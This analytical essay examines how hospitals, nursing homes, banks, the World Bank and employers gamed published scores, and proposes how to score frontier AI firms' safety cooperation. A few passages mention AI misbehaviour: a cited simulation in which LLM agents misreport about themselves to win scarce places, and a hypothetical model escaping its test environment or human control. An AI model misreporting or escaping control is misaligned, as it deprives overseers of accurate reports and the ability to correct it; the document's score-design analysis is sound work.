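In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass patients, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were.

A surgeon's reputation depended on very few deaths. About 2% of bypass patients die, so for a surgeon who operates on 100 people a year, one more death than usual raises the death rate from 2% to 3%. Few patients seem to have acted on the reports. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein found that patients of New York's better-rated surgeons and hospitals were half as likely to die as patients of the worse-rated ones, but that ratings did not change hospitals' market share (MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report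 Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*).

Surgeons could improve their figures by turning away patients who were sicker than the official data showed. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes another survey, in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose result the state did not publish.

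Refusing to operate on the sickest patients can lower the published death rate while causing more deaths. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are fairly healthy and face a 1% risk of death in surgery. The other 20 face a 10% risk with surgery and 20% without it, but the state's data do not record that they are sicker. If surgeons operate on everyone, they should expect 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 deaths, a rate of 2.8%. If they refuse the 20 sickest, the published rate falls to 1%, but the expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 0.8 + 4 = 4.8.

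Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this effect in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. Earlier studies had followed patients who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, about 1.8 million patients, whether or not surgeons chose to operate on them. They compared changes in treatment and health in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

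Bypass patients in the two states became 4–5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all the additional operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. Their death rate rose significantly under one assumption about when the cards took effect, but not under the other.

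Other researchers dispute that the cards did harm. A team at Duke University found no sign that access to bypass surgery had declined in New York, and reported that results had "improved markedly" (California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*). Dranove and colleagues reproduced much of this improvement when they looked only at patients who had surgery: the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute the fall to the selection of healthier patients.

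Their design handles that choice better, but only two states had such cards, so anything else that changed in either state could distort the result. Previous hospital care is also a crude measure of illness. They studied at most the first four years of the published cards, and warned that the long-run benefits could be large. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that systematic reviews of public reporting find mostly positive effects on patients' health, though the studies vary too widely for much confidence. The evidence that surgeons avoided risky patients is stronger than the evidence that patients were worse off overall.

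Dranove and colleagues suggested reporting on everyone with an illness rather than everyone who has an operation, since hospitals cannot easily turn away heart attack patients. Pennsylvania later produced such a report card. New York also publishes results for angioplasty, in which doctors open a blocked artery without surgery. In 2006 it began to leave out patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. According to *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support*, these patients were less likely to get angioplasty in states that published results.

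The cards also had benefits. Some sicker patients moved to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Hospitals that New York named as having unusually high death rates worked hard to improve, while mediocre ones that escaped notice mostly did not, according to research that Bevan and Hamblin cite.

### Nursing home stars in the United States

Since December 2008, the US government's Medicare agency has rated nursing homes from one to five stars. A home's rating started with the stars it received from state inspectors. It could then gain one star for good staffing and another for good "quality measures", such as few falls or bedsores. At first, homes reported their own staffing and quality data, so a home with three stars from inspectors could advertise five.

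Families, hospitals and lenders used the star ratings. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky found in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* (2016) that one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share after the ratings began, while five-star homes gained more than 6%.

Nursing homes reported their staffing on a form that covered only the two weeks before an inspection. Inspectors came about once a year, so a home could guess roughly when to bring in extra nurses. It could also overstate the number, because nobody routinely checked the form. *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System* (Katie Thomas, *New York Times*, 2014) described homes with top ratings and long records of complaints.

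Congress had already ordered a change in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, but homes did not have to submit daily payroll records until July 2016. The agency first used those records for the stars in April 2018. That summer, Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News compared the two sources. Seven in ten homes had lower staffing on the payroll records than on the old forms, with an average decrease of 12%. The records also showed how low staffing fell at weekends, which the two-week totals had hidden. The agency added weekend staffing to the rating in 2022.

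Payroll records are hard to fake because a home that reports nurses it doesn't employ will have no wage payments to match. Most of the quality measures have no similar record to check them against. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessing Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls*, compared homes' reports with hospital bills and found that homes had reported only about 58% of the falls that put residents in hospital with serious injuries. The stars still gave families useful information, especially through the inspections, but a home could look safer by not reporting its falls.

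### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking ended because of what happened inside the Bank, whereas the first two scores failed mainly because of what hospitals and surgeons did. Each year the Bank ranked up to 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company, including rules on permits, taxes and credit. It asked lawyers and accountants how the rules would apply to a standard imaginary firm, usually in the country's largest city.

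Governments used their Doing Business rank to attract investors and to claim credit at home. India announced that it wanted to reach the top 50 and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Many governments changed the rules that the World Bank measured, and some of these reforms were useful. But *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) found almost no relationship between the times that Doing Business listed for regulatory procedures and the times that firms reported. Firms in the same country had very different experiences, often because officials made separate deals with them. A government could therefore gain many places by changing a rule that few firms followed.

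Other governments lobbied the Bank. In 2017 it was seeking more capital from its member countries, including China, and Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank. The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th. After pressure from senior management, staff changed some of the inputs, and the published edition ranked China 78th, the same as the year before. Changes to the data in the 2020 edition also affected Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan.

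Bank staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020. The Bank suspended the ranking two months later and later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In September 2021 the firm attributed some of the pressure over China to Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when the pressure was applied and had since become head of the International Monetary Fund. Georgieva denied wrongdoing, and the Fund's board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The investigators also criticised the Bank for selling advice to governments that it ranked. SaferAI disclosed a similar conflict of interest when it scored a framework it had helped to write.

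The World Bank ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021. Its replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It asks experts about the law and surveys firms about what happens in practice, and it publishes scores by topic without an overall ranking. A government therefore has less to gain from a single changed answer, although it could still lobby over a topic score.

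### Banks that shrink for the end of the year

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to score large banks on how much damage their failure would do to the world's financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, weights five categories equally, including a bank's size and its links to other banks. A bank's score is roughly its share of the total for all the large banks in the sample, in hundredths of a percent.

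A high score is expensive for a bank. Banks that score from 130 to 229 must fund themselves with extra shareholders' capital worth 1% of their risk-weighted assets, and those that score from 230 to 329 need 1.5%. A bank with €400 billion of such assets and a score of 234 would need €2 billion less capital if it cut its score by about 2%, to 229.

Regulators based most of the score on figures from the last day of the financial year, so a bank could lower its score by shrinking in December and growing again in January. The easiest activity to cut is repo, very short-term lending against securities, because the loans end within days anyway. The year-end figures are accurate, but the bank is just as dangerous on most other days, and its clients find it harder to borrow around the new year.

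Researchers discovered the practice by comparing year-end figures with those from other quarters. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, a European Central Bank working paper by Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), found that systemically important banks cut a range of activities at year end. The cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain and at banks that could adjust their balance sheets more easily. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečník (2021) found a similar result in a Bank for International Settlements working paper, *Is Window Dressing by Banks Systemically Important?*, and calculated that the cuts could let some banks lower their extra capital requirements or avoid being listed as systemically important.

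Because scores are shares of a total, the practice can also hurt banks that don't take part. If every bank shrank by 2%, no score would change, but if only half of them did, the others' scores would rise, which gives honest banks a reason to copy their rivals.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed scoring banks on averages over the year. The weakness in timing doesn't mean the whole system failed. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates regulators, concluded in 2021 that the post-crisis reforms, which include the extra capital, had made large banks more resilient.

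### Workplace injury rates

American companies calculate their injury rate as the number of recorded injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A firm whose 50 employees work 100,000 hours and have two recorded injuries has a rate of 4.

Many clients refuse to hire contractors with high injury rates, and companies often link managers' bonuses to those rates. Some also reward workers, for instance by giving a prize to every member of a team that goes three months without an injury. If one of the two injured employees keeps quiet so that colleagues get their prize, the firm's rate falls from 4 to 2, but whatever caused the injury hasn't been fixed.

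Firms can also change the treatment to avoid recording an injury. Companies must record an injury that needs medical treatment but not one that needs only first aid, so closing a cut with adhesive strips instead of stitches keeps it off the record. In a 2009 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to give workers too little treatment so that an injury would not be recorded. Researchers have also found many unrecorded injuries by matching employers' records with workers' compensation claims.

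A low injury rate can mislead even if every injury is recorded. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its refineries were under control. But most recorded injuries are falls, cuts and strains, and preventing them does little to prevent an explosion.

In 2016 OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, banned employers from punishing workers who report injuries and from using procedures that would discourage a reasonable worker from reporting. It first applied the rule strictly to prizes for low injury rates. In 2018 it said employers could offer such prizes if they took other steps to encourage reporting, such as rewarding staff who point out hazards.

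Injury records still help a company that wants to find its own hazards. Publicity can also improve safety if it is based on information the company doesn't write itself. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied OSHA's press releases about serious violations that its inspectors had found. One press release had the same effect on compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as 210 more inspections would have had.

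### The equivalent risks for AI firms

Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms cover much of this behaviour, but a scorer of AI firms needs to know which move to expect.

| Case | Mechanism | Equivalent risk in scoring AI firms' cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| NHS star ratings | Effort moves from unscored patients to scored ones, and staff alter times near a cut-off | A firm sends warnings on time but stops helping rivals to fix the flaws, or backdates late warnings |
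| Heart surgery report cards | Surgeons choose the cases that count | A firm gives outside testers its safest models and makes only promises it is sure to keep |
| Nursing home stars | Homes overstate what nobody checks, or improve it just before an inspection | A firm overstates how many staff work on shared safety projects |
| Doing Business | The people being scored put pressure on the scorer | A funder or a large developer gets the scorer to change a weight or soften a finding |
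| Year-end banking figures | Banks change their conduct for the day that counts | A firm shares a burst of reports before the annual deadline and few afterwards |
| Workplace injury rates | A reward for low counts discourages reporting | A firm stops recording near misses, or defines "incident" so narrowly that it has none |

These cases are an imperfect guide, partly because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, six of which signed the White House accord. Researchers could tell that the stars made English ambulances faster because England had about 30 trusts, and services in Wales and Scotland had the same target without stars. If all six AI firms become more cooperative after a score appears, nobody will be able to compare them with similar firms that had no score, so a new law or a frightening accident could explain the change just as well.

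Small numbers also make cheating harder to spot. Suppose an ambulance trust is expected to record about 100 calls in the minute after the cut-off and records only 60. Chance alone would typically move the figure by about 10, the square root of 100, so a gap of 40 is very suspicious. If an AI firm is expected to record about five late incident reports and records three, the shortfall is also 40%, but chance alone would typically move the figure by about two, so the scorer couldn't tell whether the firm had cheated. The outcomes that matter most, such as a model escaping human control, are rarer still, so the scorer may never have enough cases to check its indicators against.

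AI also changes much faster than heart surgery or nursing care. A bypass in 1994 was similar enough to one in 1987 for researchers to compare them, and the nursing home star ratings relied on staffing forms for more than nine years before switching to payroll records. An AI scorer that took nine years to correct an indicator would be far too late. But if it changes its indicators every year, firms' scores will no longer be comparable over time, and firms will have more chances to lobby over the changes.

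A scorer with only six or nine AI firms to rate can read every incident report and talk to the engineers who received it. England had about 600 NHS organisations to rate, and the Medicare agency has roughly 15,000 nursing homes, so both relied on numbers they could process in bulk. But the AI firms are also rich, and because there are so few of them, losing the cooperation of one or two could ruin the score. In that respect, the scorer's position is closer to the World Bank's with China than to the Medicare agency's with a nursing home.

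## Choosing indicators and combining them into a score

There are so few AI firms that a scorer doesn't have to rely on whatever is easiest to count. It still has to decide what earns points and how to combine them, and most of these choices prevent one kind of gaming but allow another.

### What to measure, and on what scale

An indicator can record an act, such as sending rivals a warning, or an outcome, such as fewer accidents. Outcomes are closer to what the public cares about, and a firm cannot improve them with paperwork, but serious accidents are too rare to grade firms on. A careless firm with a 10% chance of one each year still has a 35% chance of a clean record after ten years, while a firm with half that risk has a 40% chance of at least one accident in the same period. Most points therefore have to come from acts, which a firm controls but may achieve nothing by doing. A good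 compromise is to check whether an act led the companies it was meant to help to change anything, as with incident reports. The scorer can find this out within weeks, and the firm being scored cannot bring about the change alone.

Counting a firm's reports takes little work and gives the same number whoever does it, but the firm can double that number by splitting every report in two. Judging the reports' quality takes skilled staff, who will often disagree, as the researchers who scored the White House commitments did on about a quarter of their answers. The scorer could limit that work by asking two people to mark only each firm's ten best reports of the year. In the earlier example, the firm that sent 300 reports, of which 3 were useful, would get half the credit of the firm that sent 10, of which 6 were useful.

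A threshold gives firms a clear rule, but it puts the whole reward at one point on the scale. Suppose that passing a threshold is worth 1 to a firm, and that inflating the indicator by *d* points has a downside of 0.01 × *d*², because small exaggerations are easy and large ones are risky. Any firm less than 10 points below the threshold gains by inflating its figure enough to pass. If the scorer instead uses a sliding scale with a reward of 0.05 per point, each firm inflates by 2.5 points, beyond which the added downside exceeds the added reward. This is still dishonest, but the firms can be compared accurately if they all add the same 2.5 points.

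*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows the effect in a simulation of AI agents that compete for a limited number of places by reporting on themselves. With a hard cut-off, every agent that could cross it by misreporting did so. A penalty for inaccurate reports lowered the rate to 28% but could not eliminate misreporting, because a small lie draws only a small penalty, while the place is worth the same however narrowly the agent wins it. The 100% rate follows almost automatically from the fact that these agents always chose whatever benefited them most, so it is little evidence of how many real firms would cheat. Thresholds still suit acts that a firm either does or doesn't do, such as publishing its system prompts.

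### How aviation separates reporting from blame

A firm that reports few incidents may have few, may not be looking for them, or may be keeping quiet about them. Suppose two firms each have 20 near misses in a year. One detects 15 and reports them all, while the other detects 5 and reports 2. If each report took 5 points off a starting score of 100, the open firm would score 25 and the secretive one 90. Companies that reward low injury counts have run into the same problem.

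A low incident count should therefore earn no credit, and a firm that reports nothing should get the lowest mark for incident sharing. This penalizes a firm that has nothing to report, but a frontier developer that tests its models seriously will presumably find near misses. Near misses make up most of the evidence in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

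The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, also advises against using its reports to measure trends, because people differ so much in whether they report. It does consider the reports very effective for finding hazards. The FAA's *Business Rules* add that fewer than 20% of the reports enter the database.

NASA runs this reporting scheme for the FAA, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the procedure:

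1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, with the sender's name on a separate strip.
2. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no copy unless the report describes an accident or a crime.
3. NASA deletes whatever could identify the people involved, and then passes urgent hazards to the FAA and others who need to know.

The receipt matters if the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA cannot use the report as evidence, but it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. To make reporting safer, it then waives the fine or suspension if the pilot can prove that they filed the report within 10 days, that the violation was inadvertent, and that they have had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

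The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) describes a separate scheme for companies, with stricter terms. An airline must tell the FAA about an apparent violation within 24 hours of detecting it, and normally before the FAA hears of it elsewhere. The violation must not be reckless or intentional. The airline must also stop it at once, agree on a lasting fix and later audit whether the fix worked. If the airline meets these conditions, the FAA takes no action. But if the FAA rejects the disclosure, it can generally use the contents as evidence, so an airline takes some risk by coming forward.

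AI firms could send their warnings to an independent clearing house, which would remove the sender's name, pass each warning to the other firms and give the scorer only marks for how quick and useful it was. The scorer would never see how many failures a firm had disclosed or how bad they were. The clearing house's staff should also be independent. NASA, for example, does not let the people who handle aviation reports hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines. Removing names will protect AI firms less well than it protects pilots, though, because engineers at six rival companies can often guess whose model a report describes.

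The aviation model does not always transfer to other industries. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a railway version, also run by NASA. They doubt that AI developers will be keener to join, because developers compete hard and lack the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other schemes. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that a voluntary system needs guidance from the people who will use it. AI firms could reasonably help design the reporting form, but they should not help set the score's weights.

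Wei and Heim also show why the form needs an exact definition of an incident. When US regulators were vague about which safety defects carmakers had to disclose, manufacturers denied that problems were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for a fault it had said was not a safety issue. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. An AI firm could similarly say that a model's escape from its test environment was "expected behaviour". A list of events that always count, with examples, would make this harder.

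### Credit for warnings that rivals can use

The score could measure speed with a simple rule based on the FAA's deadlines. A warning would earn full credit if sent within a day of detecting the problem, and would lose a tenth of the credit for each further day. This gives firms less reason to backdate a late warning than a single deadline would. The first notice could be two lines long, with details to follow, because a firm that must finish investigating first will send its warning too late.

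Each recipient would then mark the warning's usefulness from 0 to 100 and name the check or repair that it led to. Firms could game this by agreeing to give each other high marks. Suppose a firm's five rivals honestly think its warnings deserve 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The scorer can combine these marks by taking the average or the median (the middle mark when they are ranked). The table shows the combined score when some of the rivals, starting with the harshest, agree to give 100.

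| Rivals in the pact | Average mark | Median mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 62 | 55 |
| 2 | 73 | 60 |
| 3 | 83 | 100 |

The median holds up much better until most of the raters join the pact, and then it fails completely. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) supports using the median by proving that a single rater can manipulate an average but not a median. The proof assumes that raters want the result to be close to their own honest opinion. A colluding firm wants the highest possible mark for its partner, so it can still move the median a little, as the table shows.

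A scorer can also look for pairs of firms that rate each other unusually highly. If A gives B's warnings 85 while everyone else gives them about 50, and B is equally generous to A, they may have a deal, or they may build similar models and so learn more from each other's failures. Six firms make 15 pairs, and if the test wrongly flags 5% of honest pairs, there is roughly a 54% chance that it will flag at least one in a given year even if all 15 are honest. A flag should therefore lead only to a closer look. Engineers from outside the industry could re-mark a sample of the warnings without knowing who sent them, and the scorer could ask to see the repairs that A and B claim to have made. If all six firms had a pact, no pair would stand out, so the outside engineers need to check some warnings every year even when no pair is flagged.

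### Three firms and two kinds of average

Suppose that the scorer has marked three firms on four indicators.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety methods | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Sharing incidents | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Opening models to testers | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Keeping its own public limits | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| **Plain average** | 62.5 | 60 | 57.5 |
| **Geometric mean** | 52 | 60 | 54 |

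A ranks first under the plain average, which the Future of Life Institute uses for its six domains, but last under the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four marks multiplied together. In the plain average, A's 100 for publishing makes up for its 20 for sharing incidents, point for point. The geometric mean depends on ratios instead. A's 20 is a third of B's 60, so A would need three times B's mark on another indicator to cancel that out, which is impossible because the scale stops at 100.

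The two rules also give A different incentives to improve. One more point on any indicator adds 0.25 to A's plain average, so A will look for the easiest point to gain, probably in work it already does well. The geometric mean counteracts this effort distortion, because one more point for sharing incidents adds about 0.65 to A's score, while one more for testing adds only 0.14.

It also magnifies scoring mistakes on a firm's weakest indicator. If the scorer overlooked some of A's warnings and the correct mark for sharing incidents was 40, A's geometric mean would rise to about 62, taking it from last to first. The plain average would rise by only 5 points. A single mark of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the scale should start at about 10. The geometric mean seems to suit this purpose better, because a firm that publishes excellent research while hiding its near misses is hardly cooperating.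 The plain average is better if a point on one indicator does as much good as a point on any other. Whichever rule the scorer uses, it should also check the ranking under the other. B beats C under both, so that result is fairly solid, but A's place depends on the rule.

A minimum standard on each indicator deals with A's weakness more directly. Suppose no firm can get a grade above D if it has a mark below 40. A falls below 40 on sharing incidents and C on publishing, so only B can get a higher grade. With a minimum of 25, only A fails. Like any threshold, a minimum gives firms just below it a strong reason to inflate their marks. It can also fail firms that deserve to pass. Suppose a firm deserves 45 on all four indicators and the marks contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The firm has an 84% chance of reaching 40 on any one indicator, but only about a 50% chance of reaching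 40 on all four. The scorer would do better to set a minimum only for the most important acts, such as sharing incidents, and to fail a firm only when two people marking separately both put it below the minimum.

### Less weight for what firms can inflate

So far the four indicators have had equal weights. A natural alternative is to give more weight to the indicators that best predicted cooperation in past data. But firms will inflate an indicator more if it counts for more, which makes it less informative. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much a scorer should reduce the weights to account for this.

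Suppose that an indicator matches a firm's cooperation perfectly before anyone starts to game it. The scorer's weight, *w*, is the number of points by which its estimate of a firm's cooperation rises when the indicator rises by one, so the past data suggest a weight of 1. Firms' honest levels have a standard deviation of 10 points. Firms also differ in how much they would inflate the indicator at a weight of 1, again with a standard deviation of 10, and they inflate in proportion to the weight. The scorer knows the average amount of inflation and subtracts it. That leaves two sources of error:

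average squared error = 100 × (1 − *w*)² + 100 × *w*⁴

The first term grows when the weight is too low and the scorer understates real differences between firms. The second term comes from gaming. It contains the fourth power of the weight because the weight determines both how much firms inflate the indicator and how much that inflation moves the estimate, and the error is then squared.

| Weight | Error from understating differences | Error from gaming | Total |
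|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.68 | 10.2 | 21.4 | 31.6 |
| 0.59 | 16.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

At a weight of 1, gaming does so much damage that the scorer might as well ignore the indicator. If the scorer keeps recalculating the weight from new data, it settles at 0.68, where the data that firms produce justify the weight already in use. But Frankel and Kartik showed that the best weight is lower, in this case 0.59. The scorer has to hold it there deliberately, because firms inflate the indicator less at 0.59, so the new data would justify a weight of 0.74, and raising the weight to match would bring the gaming back.

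In this example, recalculating cuts the error from 100 to 31.6, and holding back further cuts it by only another 2.7. The model also assumes that everything a firm does to raise the indicator is useless. If firms can raise it only by real cooperation, it should get more weight. Six firms are far too few to estimate such weights statistically, so the scorer will have to judge how easily a firm could raise each indicator without cooperating, and how much firms differ in their ability to do so.

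Gaming is a problem mainly because some firms can inflate an indicator more than others, as *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) found in a model with several indicators. If every firm could inflate it by the same amount, the scorer would just subtract that amount. When firms differ, the scorer can't tell a cooperative firm from one that is good at looking cooperative. Written policies are probably the worst indicator in this respect, because a large company has lawyers and policy staff to polish them and a small lab may not. Either firm would find it much harder to change an outside engineer's opinion of a warning.

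Ball's best score gives some indicators less weight than the data suggest and others more, so that it is still right on average. This works only if readers see the total but not the separate indicators. Otherwise they will apply their own weights, and firms will inflate the indicators those readers rely on. Hiding the indicators can improve the score very little. In one version of Ball's main example, firms differ twice as much in their ability to inflate the second indicator as the first. Hiding the indicators changes the best weights from about 0.34 and 0.28 to about 0.35 and 0.27, and reduces the error by less than 1%. A safety scorer that needs public trust should not hide its indicators for such a small gain.

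Ball also proved that an open set of indicators becomes less accurate as firms care more about the result. Once banks and hospitals start to use a score, the weights that suited it when it was little known may therefore be too high on indicators that are easy to inflate.

### Criteria that firms cannot predict

A scorer can also keep firms uncertain about how they will be scored. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood made the same argument about hospitals after England's star ratings. *U.S. News*, by contrast, published the exact weights in its ranking of American law schools. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their average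 test scores, and by inventing jobs for their graduates to raise their employment figures.

Ederer and colleagues analysed when unpredictable weights work better than known ones. Suppose a firm has 10 days of engineers' time to spend on cooperation. A day spent on incident reports earns 1 point, and a day spent helping rivals fix flaws earns 0.9. If both indicators have the same known weight, the firm spends all 10 days on reports. Now suppose the scorer tosses a coin at the end of the year and counts only one indicator. Spending all 10 days on reports would then earn either 10 points or nothing. If the firm dislikes risk and values its points in proportion to their square root, it does best by spending about 5.3 days on reports and 4.7 on help.

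A firm that cares only about its average result will still spend all 10 days on reports. Unpredictable scoring therefore works only if firms fear a bad grade more than they value an equally good one. Ederer and colleagues identify two further conditions. The firm must know better than the scorer which task is easier for it, and the public must need both tasks, so that balanced effort is worth more than the same effort on one. Cooperation probably meets both of these. It is harder to say whether AI companies are cautious enough, though a company that has just sold shares to the public has good reason to fear an unexpected D.

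Unpredictability also makes the score less accurate. Ball found that adding randomness to a score of this kind does not make it a better measure. If the scorer picked two of the four indicators in the three-firm example at random, B would always get a plain average of 60, while A could get anything from 30 to 95. A might come first by luck, and nobody could tell from one year to the next whether A had improved.

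Fixed indicators allow comparison across years, but firms can prepare for them years ahead. A scorer could publish twelve indicators, use eight of them every year, and choose two of the other four by a public draw after the year ends. It would measure trends using only the eight. Firms would know every definition in advance and could not fairly complain about secret rules. In the model, letting the scorer choose the weights afterwards would work much the same, but a large developer or a funder could then pressure the scorer, as governments did with Doing Business.

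### Why a ranking discourages help

Ranking firms weakens their reasons to take care, as the two-firm example showed. In a cooperation score, ranking also discourages firms from helping rivals, because a firm that does so can lose its own place. Lazear (1989) studied this problem among employees in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*. When a company rewards workers by comparing them with colleagues, a worker can get ahead by holding the others back. Lazear concluded that smaller pay differences reduce this behaviour, which helps explain why a company might pay workers more equally than their output would justify.

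Suppose firms A and B each have 60 points, and each point is worth 0.5. A discovers a flaw that B's model also has. Warning B costs A 1 in staff time but earns A 4 points, which are worth 2. B earns 6 points for repairing the flaw quickly. A gains 1 overall, so it sends the warning. Now suppose newspapers also rank the firms, and first place is worth 3, or 1.5 each in a tie. The warning leaves A with 64 points and B with 66, so A loses the 1.5 from the tie and ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had kept quiet. If first place were worth only 1, A would lose 0.5 from the ranking and still gain 0.5 overall.

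A ranking would also distort the marks that recipients give to warnings, since each firm could move up by giving its rivals' warnings low marks. The scorer should therefore grade firms against a fixed standard instead of ranking them. Readers could still make their own ranking from the scores, but using a few broad grades would hide small differences and make first place matter less. The scorer would have to accept some gaming by firms near the boundaries between grades.

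Airlines have shown that companies can learn how they compare with each other without a public ranking. They pool safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which since 2010 has let each airline compare itself with an average that does not identify the others. A non-profit, MITRE, safeguards the data. By the programme's fifteenth year, 46 airlines accounting for over 99% of US airline operations were taking part, according to McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, which MITRE published about its own project. A private comparison could not replace a public score, because it gives customers nothing to act on, but an organisation scoring AI firms could use the same method for detailed results, such as how quickly each firm responds to warnings.

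### The annual cycle

An annual grade gives firms a reason to behave well just before it, much as some banks shrink their balance sheets every December. Suppose that a firm keeps an indicator at 40 for eleven months and raises it to 90 for the twelfth. A reading on the last day gives 90, while the average of twelve monthly readings gives about 44. Monthly averages work well for anything that leaves a dated record, such as warnings and replies to them. For things that the scorer has to test, such as whether anyone answers an urgent warning at night, tests on a few unannounced dates would cost less. A single date would have a one in twelve chance of giving this firm an undeserved 90, so three or four dates are safer.

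The scorer can also borrow a rule from the FAA, which ordinarily refuses a disclosure that a company makes during an inspection or in anticipation of one. A firm should get no credit for a warning it sends only after learning that the scorer is about to examine its records.

An average reflects real change slowly. A firm that moves from 40 to 90 on 1 July and stays there gets 65 for the year, which describes neither its old nor its new conduct. Giving the latest months more weight would fix this, but it would also bring back the incentive for a December burst. Frankel and Kartik mention research on online pricing showing that giving less weight to customers' recent behaviour leaves them less reason to manipulate it. In AI, though, conduct from early in the year may concern models that the firm has already replaced. Equal weights for all twelve months are a reasonable compromise.

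Firms can also change course just after the scorer has graded them. The July 2026 AI Safety Index, for example, came out before the White House accord, OpenAI's halted rollout and Anthropic's delay. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety frameworks without publishing a record of the changes or a reason for them. If grades stay fixed for a year, a firm that drops a burdensome commitment right after they come out can keep its old grade for almost the whole year.

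The scorer should therefore remove credit as soon as a firm abandons the commitment that earned it, but add new credit only at the next annual grade. This is fair because a firm can break a promise in a day but needs months to show that it is keeping one. However, firms may avoid making commitments they might have to withdraw. To limit this, the scorer could let a firm that gives notice and explains its reasons keep the credit for the months it kept the commitment. If a commitment is worth 12 points a year, a firm that openly withdraws it after nine months would keep 9 points, and a firm that drops it quietly would keep none.

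## Checking that what firms report is true

A scorer can take away credit for a broken commitment only if it learns of the breach. Even the AI Safety Index has to assume that companies' official reports are true. A cooperation score needs stronger evidence than these reports for the claims that earn the most points, and a penalty for false claims.

### Five levels of evidence

Suppose a firm claims that it warned its rivals about a flaw in March. The weakest evidence is the firm's own statement. A copy of the warning is slightly better, because it shows what the firm wrote, but it doesn't show that anyone sent it. A rival's confirmation that the warning arrived on 12 March is stronger, because the firm would need the rival's help to fake it. An outside inspector who reads the firm's incident log can also check whether its engineers had known about the flaw since January. Someone with continuous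 access, who works inside the firm for months, may hear about a second flaw that nobody logged.

Even a claim made without evidence is more useful if it names people who could contradict it. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model to outside testers, and it named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among those it worked with. A scorer could check this by emailing those five organizations.

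An inspector can agree with a firm's claim and still find that the firm's evidence for it is weak. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used internally. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

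The five kinds of cooperative act differ in how well a scorer can check them.

| Act | Best evidence a scorer can realistically get | What is likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and threats | Confirmation by the firms that received the warning | Warnings the firm never sent, unless someone inside looks for them |
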